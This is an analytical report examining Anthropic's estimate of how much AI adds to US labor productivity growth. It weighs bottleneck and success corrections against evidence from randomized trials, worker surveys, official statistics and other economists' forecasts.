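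This makes the estimate sensitive to tasks that rarely or never appear in Claude's data. Anthropic assumes that AI saves no time on them, so they act as bottlenecks. If AI speeds them up a little, the baseline is slightly too low, but the estimate at σ = 0.5 is too low by a larger proportion.

### What the correction does to the estimate

Anthropic reports a gain of 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year at σ = 0.5 and 2.2 to 2.6 at σ = 1.5, before any discount for failure. It also says the API figures are more sensitive to σ, so 0.7 and 2.6 must be the API figures.

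| Points added to annual US labor productivity growth | Claude.ai sample | API sample |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 (baseline) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| σ = 1, success-adjusted | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5, success-adjusted | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| σ = 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

At σ = 0.5, the bottleneck correction alone cuts the baseline by at least half, more than the success adjustment does. The two corrections overlap. The success adjustment alone lowers the Claude.ai baseline by 0.6 points, but it removes only 0.1 points after the bottleneck correction has been applied. For the API, the corresponding reductions are 0.8 and 0.1 points.

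Failures matter less when other work takes up most of the time. In an eight-hour day split equally between two tasks, only one of which AI can speed up, a fivefold speedup cuts that task from 240 minutes to 48. At a 67% success rate, Anthropic's discount for failures lowers the speedup to 2.9, so the task takes 82 minutes. But the other task still takes 240 minutes, so the total rises only from 288 minutes to 322.

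The two corrections are not independent, so subtracting both from 1.8 would be wrong. Doing so would leave 0.3 points for Claude.ai and a negative number for the API.

### Why the API figures react more

Anthropic says the API estimate changes more than the Claude.ai estimate because API use is concentrated in fewer tasks and occupations. The ten most common tasks make up 32% of API records, compared with 24% of Claude.ai conversations. API tasks also have larger speedups on average.

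In one hypothetical job, AI speeds up half the work fivefold. In another, it speeds up a quarter of the work 25-fold.

| σ | Half the work, 5 times as fast | A quarter of the work, 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The baseline method doesn't distinguish between these jobs, but the second has more work that AI doesn't speed up. This work limits the job's overall gain when tasks are complements. When tasks are substitutes, the job benefits more from the task that AI speeds up greatly.

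This effect occurs only when the speedups are concentrated in some of the tasks within a job. If AI sped up every task in an occupation fivefold, the whole occupation would speed up fivefold at any value of σ, even if there were few such occupations.

### If workers can move their time

The formula in Anthropic's footnote keeps each task's share of working time fixed, so a teacher who spends a quarter of the week on planning would still spend a quarter on it after AI speeds it up. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation that workers can shift toward the more productive tasks when tasks are substitutes.

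Letting workers choose how to divide the same total hours changes the exponent. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let t be the time spent on a task compared with before AI, so that t = 0.5 means half as much. Output of the task changes by a factor of s × t, and output of the job by (Σ w × (s × t)^ρ)^(1/ρ). If t is 1 for every task, this is Anthropic's formula.
2. Total hours stay the same, so Σ w × t = 1.
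3. Output is highest when an extra minute adds the same amount in every task. An extra minute adds an amount proportional to s^ρ × t^(ρ − 1). Setting these amounts equal makes t proportional to s^(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is s^(σ − 1).
4. Substituting this into the first expression gives a job speedup of (Σ w × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1)).

The exponent is now σ − 1 instead of (σ − 1)/σ. At σ = 0.5, the worker in the two-task job cuts the fast task from 50% of the day to 31% and spends the other 69% on the slow one. Output rises to 3.1 times its original level on the fast task and 1.4 times on the slow one. The job's speedup is 1.9, compared with 1.7 under Anthropic's formula. At σ = 1.5, the speedup is 2.6 instead of 2.5.

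Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, reach the same exponent in a model of the US labor market where firms divide workers' time to maximize output. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) instead holds time fixed as a simplification, for a job with two equally weighted tasks, and acknowledges in a footnote that letting time adjust may change the level of output.

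Whether workers can move their time between tasks matters more for Anthropic's estimate than the two-task example suggests. Suppose AI speeds up a fifth of each affected job by a factor of 9 to 12. At σ = 0.5, the fixed-time formula would reduce the 1.8 points to 0.7 or 0.8, close to what Anthropic published. If workers could move their time, the result would be 1.1 or 1.2. Including Claude.ai's average success rate would lower the fixed-time result to 0.6 or 0.7 and the other to about 0.9.

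Anthropic's exponent is −1 at σ = 0.5. If workers can move their time between tasks, the exponent is −1 at σ = 0 instead. Anthropic's figures of 0.7 to 0.9 points would then describe an extreme case, in which a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions and no task can replace any part of another. The teacher's 25% gain is an example of this case.

When σ is below 0.5, the fixed-time formula becomes hard to defend. As σ approaches zero, the job's speedup approaches 1, which is no gain. Under the formula, the teacher would spend the 8 hours saved writing lesson plans that no class will use.

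Some evidence suggests that workers shift time away from tasks exposed to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks within the same occupation and firm, using data from 2010 to 2023. When a task's exposure to the firm's AI was one standard deviation higher, job postings mentioned the related skills about 2% less over the next five years. However, job postings don't measure working time, and most of the data predate generative AI.

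*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, shows that the faster labor moves to tasks AI hasn't automated, the weaker bottlenecks become. A school can't rearrange its timetable the week teachers start using AI, but Anthropic's calculation covers ten years, which gives employers time to redesign jobs. Over that period, it is probably better to assume that workers can shift their time between tasks.

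### How easily one task can replace another

Many economists expect σ to be below one within jobs. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas considers this plausible for most real production because many jobs require every part to be done properly. For example, a cook can't skip steps in a recipe, and a program that only partly works may be useless.

Few estimates of the actual number exist. Althoff and Reichardt use 0.49, almost exactly Anthropic's lower example. They take it from Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2021), a study of Danish firms that adopted industrial robots. Those firms laid off production workers and hired technical ones. A value estimated from factory robots may not apply to how a lawyer or a programmer divides their day among tasks.

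The 0.49 should be used with the formula from Althoff and Reichardt's model, in which workers' time moves between tasks and the two-task job has a speedup of 1.9. Putting 0.49 into Anthropic's formula gives 1.7, which makes the bottleneck look more severe than it is in their model.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates an elasticity of 1.17 with a standard error of 1.64, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero and compatible with both 0.5 and 1.5. Anthropic's estimates of productivity gains at those two values differ by 1.3 percentage points a year for Claude.ai and 1.9 for the API.

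Hampole and colleagues' finding that demand moves away from AI-exposed tasks doesn't settle the question either. It fits a σ below one, since people should then spend less of their time on a task that AI speeds up. But in their model, the same shift can happen at a higher σ, as long as AI replaces labor within a task more easily than one task replaces another.

The elasticity probably also varies between jobs, although it is convenient to use one value for all of them. A marketing analyst who produces reports faster may be able to run fewer meetings, but a nurse can't replace a patient's injection with better notes.

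Anthropic applies its correction only within occupations. It adds up gains across occupations with fixed wage weights, as if the elasticity between them were one. Althoff and Reichardt use an elasticity of 1.57 between occupations, midway between published estimates of 1.34 and 1.81. In another version of their model, they use 0.90 between occupations within an industry. These values are close enough to one that Anthropic's approach seems reasonable. However, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an elasticity below one in its model of economic growth. If Jones and Tonetti are right about the economy as a whole, Anthropic's calculation misses some bottlenecks.

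An elasticity below one is therefore more plausible than the baseline's value of one, but the evidence doesn't show that it is 0.5. The success-adjusted figures of 0.8 and 0.6 are better treated as a cautious case than as a replacement for 1.2 and 1.0.

### Why a bottleneck can raise pay

A bottleneck limits how much output grows, but it can make the person who handles it more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), which Anthropic cites in its report, develops this argument. The title refers to the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one poorly done task can reduce the value of an entire product.

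In their model, a job consists of many tasks, and the value of the output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

Suppose the value of a consultant's report is the product of the quality of three tasks, each starting at 1. A machine takes over one task at the same quality, and the consultant uses the freed time to improve each of the other two by 20%. The report is now worth 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44 times as much. Since the firm can't produce it without the consultant, the consultant's pay can rise.

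This argument doesn't require the elasticity of substitution (σ) to be 0.5, since σ is exactly one when task qualities are multiplied. Pay can rise because improving one task makes the others worth more and because the worker has more time for the remaining tasks. Anthropic's formula omits quality gains, so it would miss part of this benefit.

The gain in pay may not last. If a machine can do all three tasks, the firm can sell the report without the consultant. Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that pay becomes harder to predict even before then, once full automation is a credible prospect. The worker's contribution may still be growing, but the firm has a better alternative. Firms may also need fewer lawyers if clients don't want more legal work when it becomes cheaper.

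Evidence from earlier AI supports part of the argument, but for employment rather than pay. Hampole and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure to AI reduced its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. When that exposure became more concentrated in a few tasks, by a similar amount, the share rose by about 7.5%. Jobs fared better when AI heavily affected a few tasks and left workers other tasks to move to.

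Pay also depends on how many people can do the work that remains. Anthropic estimates that the tasks people bring to Claude require 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 for all US work. If Claude took over the tasks it covers, property managers would still negotiate contracts, a skill that may earn higher pay. Travel agents would be left mostly with issuing tickets and collecting payments, which many more people could do.

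## Time savings in experiments, surveys and official statistics

The baseline estimate and both corrections to it are based on Claude's reading of transcripts. Experiments can instead measure how much faster people finish a task, including the time they spend checking the AI's output and dealing with its failures. Surveys can measure how many hours workers think they save over a whole week. Official statistics cover the entire economy but don't separate AI's contribution from other factors.

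### The trials Anthropic compared itself with

In a timed experiment, the recorded time includes failed attempts and time spent reading the output. The measured saving therefore already accounts for failure and should be compared with the success-adjusted estimate, not the baseline. However, timing stops when the participant submits the work, so errors found later are not counted.

In November, Anthropic compared its 80% time saving with randomized-trial results of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and a negative saving, but did not name the trials in its text. The results match five well-known studies, though two of the figures do not measure time savings.

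Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished a task in 56% less time. The task was to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that the task was very basic and probably resembled code the model had seen in training.

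In Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 453 professionals did short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time than those without it, and graders rated their work higher.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments with 4,867 software developers and found that those who used a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 points, so the true gain in output could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Becker and colleagues warn about such counts in general, because developers with AI may split the same work into more pieces.

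The 14% is also a gain in output, and it comes from a staged rollout, not a randomized trial. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more issues per hour, with most of the benefit going to beginners.

The table converts each result into a speedup and a time saving. The last column shows what Anthropic's 1.8-point estimate would be if AI sped up every task it affects by that amount instead of fivefold.

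| Study | Reported result | Speedup | Time saving | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 56% less time | 2.3 | 56% | 0.9 |
| Noy and Zhang | 40% less time | 1.7 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more tasks | 1.26 | 21% | 0.3 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 14% more issues an hour | 1.14 | 12% | 0.1 |
| Becker and colleagues | 19% more time | 0.84 | −19% | −0.2 |

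By the same arithmetic, the success-adjusted estimates of 1.2 and 1.0 points require average time savings of 66% and 59%. None of the five studies found savings that large. But all of them used models older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are better evidence that the baseline was too high than that the revised estimates are too high.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR ran the trial with the negative result. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects of about 1.1 million lines of code each, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that took two hours on average.

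Before starting a task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long they worked on each task, including any changes they made after another developer reviewed the code, but the reviewer's time was not counted.

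| Who estimated the effect of AI on completion time | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Developers, beforehand | −24% |
| Economists | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The raw gap between the two groups of tasks was 34%. Becker and colleagues reduced it to 19% because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39%, because the study had only 16 people.

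Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

The acceptance rate in METR's trial is not far below the 49% success rate in Anthropic's API sample. Accepting a suggestion is not the same as completing a task, but the comparison still suggests a problem with Anthropic's discount. People in the trial kept trying a tool that often failed and lost time overall, whereas the discount can never produce a slowdown.

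The setting was unusually hard for AI. The developers knew their code very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects also had strict standards for documentation and testing. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. They expected more reliable models to do better even in this setting.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended work. This is another limit, because AI may have saved the most time on those tasks.

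### Why the follow-up could not settle it

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

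METR considers the data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because of the lower pay of $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI would save 60% of the time on 30 of those hours and 4% on the rest. If the developer submits only the other 70 hours to the study, METR measures a 4% saving, while the true saving across all 100 hours is 21%.

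Agents also made task times hard to measure, because developers who worked on something else while an agent ran struggled to say how long the first task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped up these developers more than its measurements show, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger effects within the data. It found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a substantial benefit, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. All three are far below the speedups in Anthropic's transcripts, although this analysis also lacks the tasks that developers withheld.

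METR's and Anthropic's data have opposite selection biases. People bring Claude tasks they expect it to help with, while METR received tasks people didn't mind doing without AI. The average effect on all software work is probably somewhere between the two estimates, which are very far apart.

Two trials of other kinds of work also found modest savings. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave randomly chosen staff at 66 firms an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, about 5% of a 40-hour week, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work done. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin (who also co-wrote Anthropic's November study) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. The group with AI finished slightly sooner,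 though the difference was not statistically significant, and did worse on a quiz about the library afterwards.

### Hours saved, according to workers

Surveys cover the whole working week, including meetings, so they avoid the problem of choosing tasks. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked a representative sample of US workers how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without generative AI. In November 2024, those who had used AI in the previous week reported saving 5.4% of their hours on average, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

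If 26 of 100 people who work 40 hours each use AI and save 2.2 hours each, the group saves 57 of 4,000 hours, or 1.4%. If the group produces as much as before in the remaining 3,943 hours, its output per hour is about 1.4% higher. Bick, Blandin and Deming reported the same figure for all workers in 2024, and it had risen to 1.6% by August 2025.

This is the total gain in productivity since AI tools came into use. If nearly all of it has built up since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it comes to about 0.6 points a year.

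*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, such as journalism, teaching and software development. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. The study also used official records of pay and hours, which most surveys lack, and found no significant effect of AI on either. Productivity would rise only if users put the saved time into more or better work, and they may have taken longer breaks instead.

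Some surveys of technical workers produce much larger numbers. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. These estimates measure value rather than time saved, and they may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. An early look at what respondents had produced also suggested that the highest answers were exaggerated.

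The Economic Index survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 can't fill this gap. Anthropic asked about 9,700 regular Claude users what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, which doesn't measure how much time AI saves them. About 30% of the respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

Managers see less of an effect from AI than their employees do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which the blog post *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) draws on, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. An executive could easily miss a saving of an hour or two a week among some of the staff, so the surveys of managers and employees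 don't necessarily conflict.

### Time spent correcting AI output

Bick, Blandin and Deming's question is about the net effect on the week, so it should capture the time users spend fixing their own AI output, but it doesn't capture the time their colleagues spend. In a 2025 survey by BetterUp, a coaching company, and researchers at Stanford, 40% of 1,150 US employees said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't, in the past month. Those employees estimated that each case took them almost two hours to deal with.

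If each of those employees had just one such case a month, the time lost would be about 0.45% of all working hours, or more than a quarter of the 1.6% that AI saves. But this estimate relies on employees' memories of annoying incidents, and they may blame AI for poor work that a colleague would have sent anyway.

The software company Workday (2026), in *Beyond Productivity*, put the loss higher. Its survey suggests that workers lose nearly four of every ten hours AI saves to correcting, rewriting and checking its output. That would be close to Anthropic's discount of 33% to 44%, but partly by coincidence. Workday's figure covers hours lost after the AI has responded, including on work that turned out well. Anthropic's discount covers only conversations that Claude classified as unsuccessful, and workers can lose time in both ways.

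### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, the standard measure of US labor productivity, grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Quarterly figures are more volatile. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) details the latest release, and Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reprints the 2025 figures.

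| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since the fourth quarter of 2019 | 2.2% |
| 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, annualized | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annualized | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualized | 3.6% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle. But ChatGPT appeared three years into the current period, and growth over the latest year was no faster than the period's average.

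The average since 2019 is now also higher than the 1.8% that Anthropic used in November 2025. Adding the baseline estimate of 1.8 points to 2.2% would give 4.0%, so the estimate would no longer quite double the growth rate.

Part of the change comes from revisions. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged. Together with new data for the end of 2025, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. The bureau has also raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. An AI effect of a few tenths of a point a year would be no larger than these revisions.

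### How much of the growth is due to AI

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, a co-author of the customer-support study, argues that AI's effect is already visible in the national figures. *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, in The Decoder, reports his reasoning that official revisions removed about 403,000 jobs while GDP grew at a rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, so fewer people were producing more. The Decoder also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. The bureau later put that quarter's growth in nonfarm business output, a narrower measure than GDP, at only 1.5%, which makes the quarter look much less remarkable.

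The pattern across industries is more suggestive of an AI effect. Output per hour in the information sector has risen unusually fast since generative AI arrived, and much faster than the national figure, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). This fits Anthropic's finding that software developers account for the largest share of the gain. But many other things affect this sector, and its growth might add little to the national total.

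Several factors other than AI's usefulness at work could explain the national figures. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centers and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This investment adds to GDP whether or not anyone uses the data centers productively.

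The article also points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from farming, construction and other sectors with relatively low output per hour. Their departure raises the average. If 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and 10 each produce $40, the average is $94. If five of the lower-output workers leave, the average rises by 3% to nearly $97 without anyone becoming more productive.

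In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), economists discussing the strong productivity figures talked about high spending and weak hiring. The article doesn't mention AI. One of them, Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo, thought productivity might be growing more slowly than it could because so few people were moving to jobs that suit them better.

Total factor productivity (TFP) removes some of these effects because it accounts for the amount of equipment people work with. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also accounts for how hard businesses are running their workers and machines. Luck points out in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that this version grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5%. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity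 Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, gets a similarly low 0.2% for the end of 2025 from the bank's data.

These numbers are well below the 0.6 to 0.7 points that Anthropic's success-adjusted estimates imply for TFP. But errors in measuring output, labor or capital end up in TFP. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* warns that a new era is usually obvious only in hindsight. Economists didn't recognize the 1990s surge until it was well under way.

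Furman takes a middle position, estimating in Yicai's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) that AI may have added about half a percentage point of growth in total since 2019. Furman says perhaps 10% of firms have learned to get large gains from AI, while most barely use it and some have become less productive because they are paying people to work out how to use it. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no effect from AI and calculates that TFP has fallen in 2026.

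Economists at the Federal Reserve Board take a similar view to Mihov's. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which is a good reason to expect a small effect at this stage.

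### Gains today and gains at universal adoption

Anthropic's estimates assume universal adoption, so they can't be compared directly with a survey or a growth figure from 2025. To make the comparison easier, the table converts each estimate into the hours an average worker would have to save in a 40-hour week, for the same output, by the end of the decade.

| Estimate or measurement | Hours saved per 40-hour week |
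|---|---|
| Baseline estimate, everyone | 6.6 |
| Success-adjusted, Claude.ai, everyone | 4.5 |
| Success-adjusted, API, everyone | 3.8 |
| Adjusted for success and bottlenecks, everyone | 2.3 to 3.1 |
| US workers who used AI, November 2024 | 2.2 |
| Danish workers who used AI | about 1 |
| All US workers, August 2025 | 0.6 |

The low figure for all US workers is consistent with Anthropic's estimates because most workers were not yet using AI much, so the figure for users is a better test. If everyone saved as much time as US users did in 2024, productivity would rise by almost 6% over the decade, or nearly 0.6 points a year. This is about half the success-adjusted estimates and close to the lowest figure Anthropic published, which also allows for bottlenecks. That makes sense, because people who report on their whole week have already accounted for failures and tasks that AI doesn't speed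 up.

The success-adjusted estimates would be right only if the average worker saved about twice as much time as users did in 2024. That could happen without better models if people used AI for more of the tasks it already handles well. But early adopters may be the people with the most to gain from AI, in which case the average saving among users would fall as others started using it.

Trials and surveys both support Anthropic's decision to lower the baseline, and they suggest that the cut may have been too small for the tools of 2025. METR's second experiment is the closest in time to Anthropic's data, and it probably understates the gain by an unknown amount. Official statistics are the weakest test. Even if the success-adjusted estimates are correct, AI's contribution would be small while few firms use it heavily, and it could not yet be distinguished in the bureau's figures from the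 effects of a construction boom or a change in who is working.

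## What the revision implies for growth forecasts

A cut of 0.6 or 0.8 percentage points a year adds up over a decade. Anthropic's formula sums logarithms, so 1.8 points a year for ten years totals 0.18. Output per worker would end up e^0.18, or about 1.2, times what it would be without AI. The table converts the other estimates the same way.

| Estimate | Points a year | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
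|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.8 | 9% | 20% |
| Success-adjusted, Claude.ai | 1.2 | 6% | 13% |
| Success-adjusted, API | 1.0 | 5% | 11% |
| Adjusted for success and bottlenecks, Claude.ai | 0.8 | 4% | 8% |
| Adjusted for success and bottlenecks, API | 0.6 | 3% | 6% |

The US economy produces over $30 trillion a year, according to Anthropic's page for its scenario tool. For an economy of that size, the revision lowers projected yearly output at the end of the decade by $2 trillion to $3 trillion, assuming working hours don't change.

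The cut also means that gains in output per worker would arrive later. The ten-year gain under the Claude.ai estimate would take less than seven years at the baseline rate, and the ten-year gain under the API estimate would take less than six.

### The late 1990s as a yardstick

Appel and colleagues argue that the lower estimate is still large, because one extra point a year would return US productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s and early 2000s. A rough check suggests that it would fall short. In the November study, total factor productivity (TFP) growth averaged 0.7% a year from 2015 to 2024 and 1.6% from 1995 to 2004. One extra point of labor productivity growth is 0.6 points of TFP growth, which would raise the recent average only to 1.3%. The Claude.ai estimate would raise it to 1.4%, and the baseline would have raised it to 1.8%, above the 1995 to 2004 average.

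The result is more favorable to Anthropic with a more recent starting point. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, put average TFP growth at 0.97% over the five years to 2025. Adding 0.6 percentage points gives about 1.6%. Anthropic's remark is therefore roughly right, provided that the faster growth of recent years continues without AI's contribution, though the two averages may come from different data series.

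Karger and colleagues also cite an estimate that information technology added 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the late 1990s. Anthropic's success-adjusted estimates imply 0.6 to 0.7 points, so AI would add about as much as computers and the early internet did. The baseline estimate implied about two-thirds more.

Even if productivity grew as fast as it did in the 1990s, GDP would grow more slowly than it did then, because the number of workers now grows more slowly. Korinek and colleagues assume that the labor force will grow by 0.33% a year. If output per worker grew by 2.8% a year (the 1.8% average in the November study plus one percentage point), GDP would grow by about 3.1%, compared with 4.7% in 1999.

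### Estimates from other economic models

Other economists report AI's effect in different units, so their figures need converting before comparison with Anthropic's. Anthropic divides TFP growth by 0.6 to get labor productivity growth, which assumes that investment keeps pace with output. This conversion leaves out improvements in labor quality, which RAND, a research organization, lists as a component of labor productivity growth alongside capital and TFP.

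The forecast from Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 model Anthropic adapted, is at the low end. Karger and colleagues give his estimate as about 0.07 points of TFP growth a year, and a 2025 column in The Spokesman-Review gives 0.05. Either figure converts to about 0.1 points of annual labor productivity growth, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's success-adjusted estimates.

Two inputs can account for nearly all of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Anthropic's baseline of 1.8 points. If AI saved 27% of the time on each task, the average in the experiments Acemoglu used, instead of 80%, Anthropic's estimate would fall to 0.35 points. If AI were also worth using for only a quarter of those tasks, as he assumed, it would fall to 0.09. The close match with Acemoglu's estimate is partly luck, since he and Anthropic also count different tasks. But the disagreement is mainly about how much time AI saves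 and how often it is worth the cost, which workplace evidence can help settle.

Estimates by the OECD's economists are in the middle. In 2024, Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 points to annual labor productivity growth. Their 2025 work, as Karger and colleagues report it, gives 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries where AI can affect a large share of the work. Anthropic's baseline was above the 2025 range, and its success-adjusted estimates are in the upper half of it.

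Karger and colleagues also describe a 2024 paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points of TFP growth, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks are profitable to automate. In 2023, Goldman Sachs predicted 1.5 points of labor productivity growth.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will make productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035. That total is about a tenth of the gain Goldman Sachs forecasts, which is 1.5 points every year for a decade. Korinek and colleagues list a 2025 Penn Wharton paper among forecasts comparable to Goldman Sachs's, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% that Karger and colleagues report.

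| Estimate | As published | Points of labor productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.05 to 0.07 points of TFP a year | about 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% in total by 2035 | about 0.15 |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP a year | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic, success-adjusted | 1.0 to 1.2 points a year | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points of TFP a year | 0.8 to 2.2 |
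| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, baseline | 1.8 points a year | 1.8 |

The revision moved Anthropic's estimate from near the top of this group to somewhere above the middle, but the estimates rest on different assumptions. Acemoglu, the OECD economists, and Aghion and Bunel all allow for firms that adopt AI slowly or find it unprofitable, while Anthropic assumes that everyone adopts it. On the other hand, Anthropic needs an explicit discount for failure, which Acemoglu's experimental data already reflect.

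Slow adoption could lower Anthropic's estimate far more than accounting for failed tasks did. If people used AI for only 40% of the work it could help with by the end of the decade, the Claude.ai estimate would fall from 1.2 percentage points to about 0.5, in the lower part of the OECD's range. At 10%, the share Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026, it would fall to 0.1, the same as Acemoglu's estimate.

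### Official projections

Official forecasters expect much less from AI than Anthropic's calculation implies. In its February outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth while an aging population holds back the labor supply. AEI, a think tank, reports that the forecast includes a boost from AI of 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036.

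CBO (2026) projects that potential GDP, roughly what the economy can produce without overheating, will grow by 2.1% a year until 2030 and by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. Growth slows because productivity growth weakens, even with the help from AI. If CBO replaced its estimate that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth with Anthropic's API estimate, growth in the later period would be 2.7% a year instead of 1.8%.

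According to AEI, the White House forecasts average GDP growth of 3.0%, while the budget office forecasts 1.8%. Anthropic's Claude.ai estimate would close almost all of that gap, but only if adoption became universal on schedule.

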